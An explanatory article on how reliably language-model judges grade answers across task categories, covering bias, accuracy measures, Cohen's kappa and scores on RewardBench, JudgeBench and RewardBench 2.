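# How reliable language-model judges are across task categories

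## What is a language-model judge, and how is its reliability measured?

A language-model judge is a large language model that developers use to grade text, usually the answers of other language models. It receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a score, a choice or a short verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, decide which version to release, supply a training signal, and pick the best of several candidate answers to show a user. An unreliable judge makes all of these uses less reliable, so researchers also test the judges. In such a test, called a meta-evaluation, they run the judge on answers whose quality has already been labeled and count how often its verdict matches the label. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, although some are only opinions.

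*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the evaluation as whatever the model generates from an input x joined to a context C, where x is the material being evaluated and C is the rest of the prompt. This simple definition shows where reliability can fail, because a different model, a noisier input or a small change in the prompt's wording can each change the verdict. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt on a particular set of answers.

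The use of language models as judges spread quickly after 2023. Until then, developers graded free text with people, who are slow and expensive, or with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text and do badly on stories or instructions. Chat assistants made the problem worse. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that the standard tests of the day hardly distinguished a chat model that users liked from the base model it was built on. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge and found that, leaving ties aside, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also gave reasons for its verdicts and could grade more answers than any panel of people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds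 of documented deployments in industry.

### Forms of judging

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose two systems are asked to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Answer A describes scattered light, answer B describes the reflection of the sea, and the judge returns "A". Some judge prompts also allow a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and scores it, for example returning 8 out of 10 for answer A.

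In rubric-based judging, the judge checks the answer against stated criteria. For example, it checks whether the answer mentions scattering, avoids words a child would not know and stays under a hundred words, then reports that the answer meets two of the three criteria. In reference-based judging, the prompt also contains a reference answer known to be correct. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra", the judge marks "Canberra, although many people think it is Sydney" as correct. Rubrics and references can both be used to judge a single answer or compare a pair.

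The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging often depends on how many verdicts each requires. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 verdicts per question, and among twenty systems it takes 190. Pointwise judging needs only one verdict per answer, but Zheng and colleagues note that it can miss small differences between two answers and that its scores are likely to drift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

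A reward model does a similar job by other means. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people or automatic checks have already ranked, and it outputs one number per answer, with no explanation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, the probability that answer 1 is the preferred one is

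P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% predicted chance that the first answer is preferred, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. Only the difference matters, so a single reward is hard to read as a grade. A developer can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers cannot affect its scores. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also tested two kinds of hybrid. Developers train fine-tuned judges on human preferences or on a stronger model's verdicts, while multi-agent judges use several models that debate before a verdict.

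### Where the ground truth comes from

Researchers take their labels from known answers, program checks, experts, crowds or other models, and agreement means something different in each case.

Exam questions with known answers give the most reliable labels with the least effort. Tan and colleagues sampled several responses from one model to hard exam, logic and competition questions, kept the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The automatic checker had marked some correct solutions wrong because of their formatting, so they had a second model re-read the solutions and removed every response on which the model and the checker disagreed. Agreement with these labels shows that a judge can tell a right result from a wrong one, but it doesn't test whether the judge can evaluate the reasoning, since a lucky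 guess and a sound derivation get the same label.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. In one part of their benchmark (a fixed test set), Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, for example that the answer must not contain the letter u, and wrote short functions to test for it. Test cases do the same for coding problems. Agreement shows only that the judge matches the program on the property being tested, so the team also read each example to make sure that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer in some other way.

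Experts can grade tasks that no program can check. When a language-model judge agrees with them, it reaches the verdict a trained person would reach, but how much that agreement means depends on who the experts were. Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 labellers as experts because most were graduate students, which is a reasonable standard for general questions but a weak one for medicine or law.

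Crowd preference is a cheaper and broader standard for testing a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a website built by Zheng and colleagues, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. A judge that agrees with these votes predicts what users like. Tan and colleagues object that people who face a hard problem under time pressure may favour the longer or more plausible answer, in which case a judge can score well by making the same mistake.

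The last source of labels is other models. For their questions on factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues asked two language models independently whether each answer was accurate and kept the label only if both agreed, with spot checks by hand. A judge's agreement with these labels therefore measures its agreement with the two models. If both models make the same mistake, the wrong label is treated as correct. The rule also removes answers on which the models disagreed, which are probably among the harder ones.

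A single benchmark can mix several of these label sources. In RewardBench 2, the labels come from program checks in one domain, from majority votes verified by hand in another, and from the two agreeing models in a third. The overall score is a plain average over six domains, so it combines agreement with different kinds of labels.

### Accuracy, answer order and the score of a guesser

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It is easy to misread because the score from guessing depends on the test's format.

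The main complication is position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues exposed it by having one model answer each question twice, which gave pairs of nearly equal quality, and then showing each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases, and the other early judges did worse. Norman and colleagues measure the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the answer in the first position. Across 21 judges in spring 2026, they found values from 0.002 to 0.192; at 0.192, one position wins about 69% of the time. They separately report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order does. Both measures are necessary because a judge that chose at random would show no position bias but would still flip on half of the pairs.

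To measure two-order accuracy, Tan and colleagues run the judge on each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and count the pair as correct only if both verdicts pick the right answer, or one does and the other is a tie. A judge that guesses independently each time has a ½ × ½, or 25%, chance of getting a pair right, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as their random baseline and describe most of their fine-tuned judges as significantly below it, although under their scoring rule a judge that scores 35% does better than independent guessing.

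Most of RewardBench 2 uses a choice among four answers, which also has a 25% baseline. The table compares the formats for a judge that always guesses and a hypothetical judge that can identify the right answer on 40% of items and guesses on the rest.

| Format | Pure guessing | Can tell on 40% of items, guesses on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, shown in one order | 50% | 70% |
| One pair, both orders must be right | 25% | 55% |
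| One pair, with "tie" as a third possible label | 33% | 60% |
| Best of four answers | 25% | 55% |

The judge in the right-hand column has the same ability in every row, yet its score varies by 15 points. Percentages from studies with different formats therefore can't be compared without correcting for chance. Subtracting the chance score and dividing by 100% minus the chance score gives 40% in every row, but only because the example assumes the judge either knows the answer or guesses at random. A real judge may rule out two of four answers and guess between the other two, or guess the same way in both orders.

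Test-retest reliability is the judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. It depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A stable judge isn't necessarily a good one, since a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but had the largest position bias of all 21 judges.

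### False acceptance, false rejection and balanced accuracy

A pointwise judge that passes or fails answers can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong or harmful answers it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of good answers it fails. Accuracy combines the two rates, with weights set by the base rate, which is the share of answers that are good. When nearly all answers are good, accuracy can be high even if the judge makes the more serious error of passing most of the bad ones.

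*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from work at Meta in which 83 of 1,000 labelled answers violated a safety policy. The paper compares two judges. The last column below adds an imaginary judge that passes every answer.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers passed (of 83) | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| Acceptable answers failed (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
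| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

By accuracy the useless judge wins. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers passed and the share of bad answers failed, so each class counts for half however rare it is:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − false rejection rate)] / 2

It ranks Judge A, which missed 24% of the violations, above Judge B, which missed 43%. Collot and colleagues also simulated choosing among random judges by different measures. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75% of runs, compared with 68% for accuracy. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so half were worse than chance, and the size of that advantage should not be assumed to hold for real judges.

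Balanced accuracy has limits too. It treats both errors as equally bad, so a team that considers one missed violation worse than ten false alarms has to look at the two rates separately. It also doesn't show what share of flagged answers are real violations. Only 63 of the 196 answers that Judge A flagged, about a third, were real violations, and that share falls as violations become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

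### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, half of them correct.

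| Balanced pool | Actually correct | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 45 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 45 |

Observed agreement is 0.90. The judge's labels and the ground-truth labels are each "correct" for half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In a second pool, 90 of the 100 answers are correct.

| Lopsided pool | Actually correct | Actually wrong |
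|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 |

Observed agreement is again 0.90. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The lower kappa is appropriate because this judge passes half of the wrong answers.

Kappa can also fall when the judge has not changed. If the judge from the balanced pool, with its 10% error rate in each direction, grades the lopsided pool, it passes 81 of the 90 correct answers and 1 of the 10 wrong ones. Agreement and balanced accuracy both stay at 0.90, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Collot and colleagues therefore reject kappa for choosing judges, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant where the truth is known. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used kappa in an early version, then replaced it with a close relative, Scott's pi, because of kappa's documented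 theoretical problems. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, want a chance-corrected figure as the headline for every judge.

They report that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But with the chance level of one third that they assume for three evenly used labels, 85% would give about 0.78. Part of the gap comes from ties rather than chance, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, while the two pools above show the reverse (0.50 against 0.82). Kappa is still useful as a warning when reported beside raw agreement, and it is safest to compare kappas between judges that graded the same items.

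### People as a yardstick

When the labels come from people, a judge can't be expected to match all of them. The human agreement rate, which is how often two people agree on the same items, is a reference point for what is attainable. On MT-Bench, with ties left out, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 81% of the time and that GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time. A judge can exceed the human rate just by being less erratic than individual people, so GPT-4's higher figure does not mean it is better than a person at the task. For example, if each person independently sides with the majority view 90% of the time, two people agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

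The agreement rate also depends on the material. In the same study, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two systems being compared grew, so a test made up mostly of lopsided comparisons raises agreement rates for any judge. Thakur and colleagues looked for a task with almost no human disagreement. They had language-model judges mark trivia answers against reference answers, a task on which individual annotators matched the majority vote of three people 98.5% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain the judges' errors on this task, and the best judge still scored 8 points below people on Scott's pi.

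### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A judge can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many individual answers. Thakur and colleagues had judges grade nine question-answering systems, then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the human ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Mistral 7B, a small judge whose scores differed visibly from people's, reached 0.98. A crude text search that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference string reached 0.99.

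The formula that Collot and colleagues use to argue for balanced accuracy explains why. If a system's true share of correct answers is x, the share the judge passes is

measured pass rate = (1 − false rejection rate) × x + false acceptance rate × (1 − x)

If a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, three systems that are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time will have pass rates of 60%, 64% and 68%. The ranking is correct, but the 10-point gaps between systems shrink to 4 points, because each true difference is multiplied by one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates (1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4). Telling the systems apart with the same confidence then takes roughly six times as many answers as with an error-free judge.

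This assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system. If the weakest of the three writes unusually persuasive wrong answers and the judge passes 60% of them, that system's measured rate rises to 70% and it takes first place. Thakur and colleagues found such differences with Gemma 2B, a very small judge, which gave some systems higher scores than people did and others much lower ones. Their nine systems also ranged from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge that can rank such different systems may fail to rank two successive versions of one model. A judge that is equally strict or lenient with every system is acceptable for compiling a leaderboard, but not for deciding whether a particular answer reaches a user, because there is no average over which its errors could cancel out.

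## How do scores differ by category when the same judges are tested on all of them?

A reliability figure depends on the judge, the prompt and the answers, so a fair comparison of categories has to use the same judges and the same prompt on all of them. Few studies have done this, and their benchmarks differ in how they divide the categories and where the labels come from.

### RewardBench

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 to test reward models, and other researchers soon used it for prompted judges as well. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50%. The items fall into four groups: chat, "chat-hard", safety and reasoning. Chat-hard pairs a good answer with one that reads well but responds to a slightly different request, and reasoning covers mathematics and code. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)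 collects published scores (in %), including these:

| Judge | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.1 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (a reward model) | 95.8 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

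All four prompted judges scored highest on chat and lowest on chat-hard, with gaps of 17 to 27 points. Both groups contain everyday requests, so how the researchers chose the wrong answer mattered more here than the subject did.

The benchmark soon stopped distinguishing between strong models. Tan and colleagues report that the best model reached 97% on the mathematics and code items. They suspect contamination, because the mathematics items overlap with a public dataset widely used to train reward models. This is a reason to distrust the high reasoning scores in the table, especially the reward model's.

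### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to be harder. They built its 350 pairs from existing question sets that came with a way to check answers:

- 154 knowledge pairs from MMLU-Pro, a set of college exam questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each
- 98 reasoning pairs from the logic puzzles in LiveBench, a benchmark that adds new questions every month
- 56 mathematics pairs from the competition problems in LiveBench
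- 42 coding pairs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems

GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. If different models had written them, a judge could have learned to prefer the stronger model's style, or its own, without checking the answer. The drawback is that GPT-4o also had to judge these pairs, which were selected because its answers to the question were inconsistent.

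To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. They conclude that Claude's pairs are harder to tell apart in general. Claude's drop of almost 20 points is as large as many of the differences between categories below.

In the main comparison, each model received the same prompt, with instructions to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates. The scores are two-order accuracies in percent. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The user can set o3-mini's reasoning effort.

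| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
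| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The order of the categories depends on the judge. GPT-4o did best on mathematics and o3-mini at high effort did best on coding, though both did worst on knowledge. Coding was the strongest category for DeepSeek-R1 but by far the weakest for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same in every category.

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by 20 points in the reasoning category and 17 in coding, but by less than 5 in knowledge and in mathematics. Tan and colleagues also found that a model's overall accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy when it solved the same problems itself.

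Some of these differences are too small to trust. GPT-4o judged 25 of the 42 coding pairs correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. Its coding score therefore can't be reliably distinguished from its 50.7% on knowledge or its 75.0% on mathematics. The 24-point gap between knowledge and mathematics is more reliable because both samples are larger. Llama scored lowest on coding, but by only 4 points, which could easily be chance with 42 pairs. Gemini's 38-point gap between coding and mathematics is very unlikely to be chance. Even o3-mini's perfect score on the 42 coding pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92%.

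### Were the judges guessing?

Under Tan and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge that guesses afresh each time scores only 25%, or 33% if it can also call a tie and picks each of the three verdicts equally often. The rule therefore doesn't support their claim that GPT-4o did no better than guessing when it scored 50.9% with a simple prompt that asked only for a choice. It also doesn't support their abstract's description of many strong models as "just slightly better than random guessing".

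A baseline of 50% does fit one kind of uninformed judge, one that always picks the longer answer. It will pick the same answer in both orders, and if length is unrelated to correctness, it will be right about half the time. To tell whether a judge that scores 50% has any skill, we also need to know how often it gives the same wrong verdict in both orders.

Norman and colleagues later published figures that allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, is right in both orders. On JudgeBench it chose correctly on 67.6% of pairs shown in one order, and it changed its verdict on 38.0% of pairs when the order changed. A changed verdict is right in only one of the two orders, so about half of them, or 19 points, count toward the 67.6%. The remaining 49 points come from pairs it got right both times, which is close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured with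 a different prompt. It was wrong both times on about one pair in seven. A judge with stable but uninformed preferences would be wrong both times as often as it was right both times, so GPT-4o-mini was clearly not guessing. Its main weakness was that its verdict often depended on the order.

The baseline also matters for the comparison with reward models. Tan and colleagues note that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, at 64.3% overall. But Claude gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes when the answers are swapped, while a reward model is unaffected by order and would score 50% by guessing. Unless Claude never reversed itself, its accuracy in a single order must be higher than 64.3%, so it is probably more accurate than the reward model. The reward models did worse on coding, where four of the five scored exactly 50.0% (21 of 42 pairs) and the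 fifth scored 54.8%, so there is no sign that any of them could tell working code from broken code.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, in six domains that were labeled in very different ways. Most items had one right answer among four.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, plus subtle errors that a model wrote on instruction | GPT-4o, confirmed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
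| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that broke an added constraint | Short programs |
| Mathematics | 183 | Ordinary mistakes | Majority vote of model answers, then a check of every item by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Answers that complied with a request they should have declined | GPT-4o with written rubrics, and a check of half the items by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to an altered version of the prompt | The way the team built the items |
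| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers set against several equally good ones | The team itself |

For mathematics, the team sampled five answers from each of several models and took the most common result as correct. A small model then marked each answer against that result, but it was unreliable when answers differed in rounding or units, so people checked every item. For instruction following, all four answers to a prompt came from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by picking out the model that writes better.

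The safety domain doesn't test whether judges reward needless refusals. Every item sets one answer that properly declines, in full or in part, against three that comply, so a judge that always preferred the refusal would score 100%. Most recent models declined these requests correctly, so the team had to use older or deliberately unguarded models, and system prompts that worked as simple jailbreaks, to get enough bad answers. Some of those answers may therefore be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to safety.

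These are the scores, in percent, of the eight prompted judges in the main results:

| Judge | Factuality | Instruction following | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
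| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 | 35.9 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.8 | 41.2 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

All eight judges scored lowest on precise instruction following, at 33% to 55%. Six scored highest on safety, where seven of the eight scored between 86% and 91%. Guessing scores 25% in every domain except ties, which has its own scoring formula. GPT-4o scored 33.1% on instruction following, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because the margin of error on 160 prompts is about 7 points either way.

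The order of those two domains again varies by judge. GPT-4.1 had the best factuality score but did worse on mathematics than its smaller version. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash by 28 points on mathematics. That is a strange result for a stronger model, and the prompt or the handling of its output may be partly responsible. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result. This gives every judge a small advantage that a user who picks one prompt in advance wouldn't have.

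The safety and instruction labels were made differently, so the scores alone don't show that these judges are reliable on safety and unreliable on instructions. A program decides whether an answer contains a forbidden letter, so a low instruction score means that the judge missed clear-cut errors. GPT-4o used rubrics to decide which answers declined properly, so a high safety score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o's reading of those rubrics. The factuality scores have the same weakness.

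Helping to label items doesn't guarantee a judge a high score on them, though. The version of GPT-4o that helped label the factuality items later scored only 56.8% on them as a judge. Items stayed in the set only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the labelled answer out of the four, which removed about 30% of them. Claude had therefore agreed with the label on every remaining item, yet it scored 73.3% as a judge. The main reason for the gap is probably that the labelling prompt asked which answer was most accurate, whereas the judging prompt asked which was best. If so, a judge can identify the most accurate answer and still pick another as best.

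Scores on RewardBench 2 were about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly because judges choose among four answers instead of two. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on the first benchmark. If it either knew the answer or guessed on each question, it would score about 80% with four answers. It scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2, so most of the drop must come from harder items and new domains.

### Newer models on RewardBench 2

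Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested newer judges on five of the six domains, all except ties, and checked whether written guidance would help. For each domain, they gave a strong model 100 labelled items and the judge's attempts at them, and had it write short instructions for judging that kind of item. They tried several versions, kept the one that did best on the 100 items, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they had a model write a new rubric for every prompt.

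| Judge | Factuality | Instruction following | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with learned guidance | 64.3 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 93.3 | 80.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its own rubrics | 65.0 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 60.9 | 87.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with learned guidance | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 | 86.8 |

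Without guidance, instruction following was again the weakest domain for both models. Safety, the strongest domain for most of the 2025 judges, was below factuality and mathematics for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding a page of instructions raised its safety score by 28 points. The judge evidently could already tell a refusal from a compliant answer and only needed to be told that this benchmark counts the refusal as correct. So a safety score can depend heavily on whether the judge has been told the policy behind the labels.

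Instruction following improved just as much for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 45.0% to 76.1%. Only 60 prompts remained for testing in that domain, but a 31-point gain is too large to attribute to the small sample. Even with guidance on what to look for, a small judge may still fail to find it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained 24 points on safety but only 13 on instruction following, where it reached 42.8%.

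Writing a rubric for each prompt raised DeepSeek's score on instruction following by 12 points and lowered it on safety by 7. The safety score may have dropped because the model writes the rubric from the prompt alone. For a harmful request, it may list what a complete answer should contain and then reward the answers that comply.

Instructions learned in one domain could also lower scores in another. Those learned on the focus items cut Qwen3-8B's factuality score by about a fifth. The team's single set of instructions for all of JudgeBench's categories helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-8B, which struggled to follow its branching rules. A general prompt used for every task is therefore likely to suit some categories better than others.

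*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long answers and reports that most trained reward models reach about 70% on mathematical reasoning, while prompted judges pass 90%. The 90% figure can't apply to all prompted judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90.2% in its best category, but neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 74% in any category. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests 22 judges on instruction following alone, and even the best one scores well below people.

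### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs of JudgeBench and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. They used one prompt template and a temperature of 0 throughout. MT-Bench covers human preference in open-ended chat, JudgeBench covers objective correctness, and RewardBench covers a mixture of chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives Cohen's kappa for some of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in parentheses.

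| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.44 (12) | 0.69 (6) | 0.88 (3) |
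| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| Range of all 21 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.62–0.90 |

Of the 21 judges, 11 moved by at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Norman and colleagues write that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top three on every benchmark, but their ranking puts Opus fourth on RewardBench.

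Many of the changes in rank occur because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close. The twelve judges from 6th to 17th place are within 0.03 of each other, which is about the margin of error for a single kappa on that many pairs, so MiniMax could easily have placed 10th instead of 17th. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger than the noise. OpenAI's newer models became much better at finding the correct answer on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61, but their agreement with people about chat on MT-Bench barely changed, at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

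### Why the chat scores look so low

The best judges have nearly perfect kappas on hard exam questions and mediocre ones on chat, but much of this contrast comes from the pairs that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues leave those pairs out of their raw agreement of 85% but include them in the matching kappa of about 0.48.

Ties can lower a judge's kappa substantially. Suppose people call 18% of pairs a tie and the judge never does. If the judge matches people on 85% of the other pairs, it matches them on 0.85 × 0.82, or about 70%, of all pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%, so kappa is about 0.49. Without ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In this example, correcting for chance lowers the score by 15 points, and the ties lower it by another 21.

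On the pairs that people did not call a tie, the 21 judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed with each other on 81% of such pairs, so the judges are all close to the human rate, which would explain why better models hardly gain there. The kappas still reflect how judges handle ties, because a judge that never calls a tie is wrong about every pair that people consider equal.

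JudgeBench has no tied labels, but a milder form of the problem seems to affect it too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93 when the two labels are equally common, but its reported kappa is 0.84. The model probably returned some ties or unusable verdicts that are counted in one figure but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower raw accuracy, 95.6%, but a higher kappa, so the best judge on JudgeBench depends on the measure.

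RewardBench can have the opposite problem. Its standard loading script for prompted judges puts the better answer first every time, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score and a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answer order before testing.

Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted reasoning in most of the models that have it, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. They list no restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, and these two rose by 6 and 12 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Reasoning may have helped them, although Claude Opus 4.6 came first on JudgeBench without it. Given how much o3-mini gained from extra reasoning effort, the scores for models such as GPT-5.4 probably understate what they can do with reasoning on.

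The study also gives no scores for the separate categories within JudgeBench, and it wrongly describes them as including creative writing. It shows that the best judges of 2026 make few errors on these 350 pairs, but not whether the remaining errors are still concentrated in knowledge. The questions have been public since 2024, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) is broader, with eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code, chat, instruction following and writing, but it uses them to study how the choice of numerical scale affects judges' scores.

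## Can judges tell correct mathematics from incorrect mathematics?

The mathematics items in JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 mainly test whether a judge can pick out the solution with the right final answer. In practice, judges of mathematics do three different jobs. The easiest is checking whether a final answer matches a reference. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right. Grading a written proof is harder still, because one broken step can invalidate the argument even if the conclusion is true.

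Recent judges are about 99% accurate at deciding whether a final answer matches a reference answer. Without a reference, small judges that reason before answering got 85% right on a small set of school competition problems, and judges do much worse on harder problems. When shown a correct solution, the best judges tested in 2026 agreed with experts on whether an olympiad proof should pass in 84% to 88% of cases.

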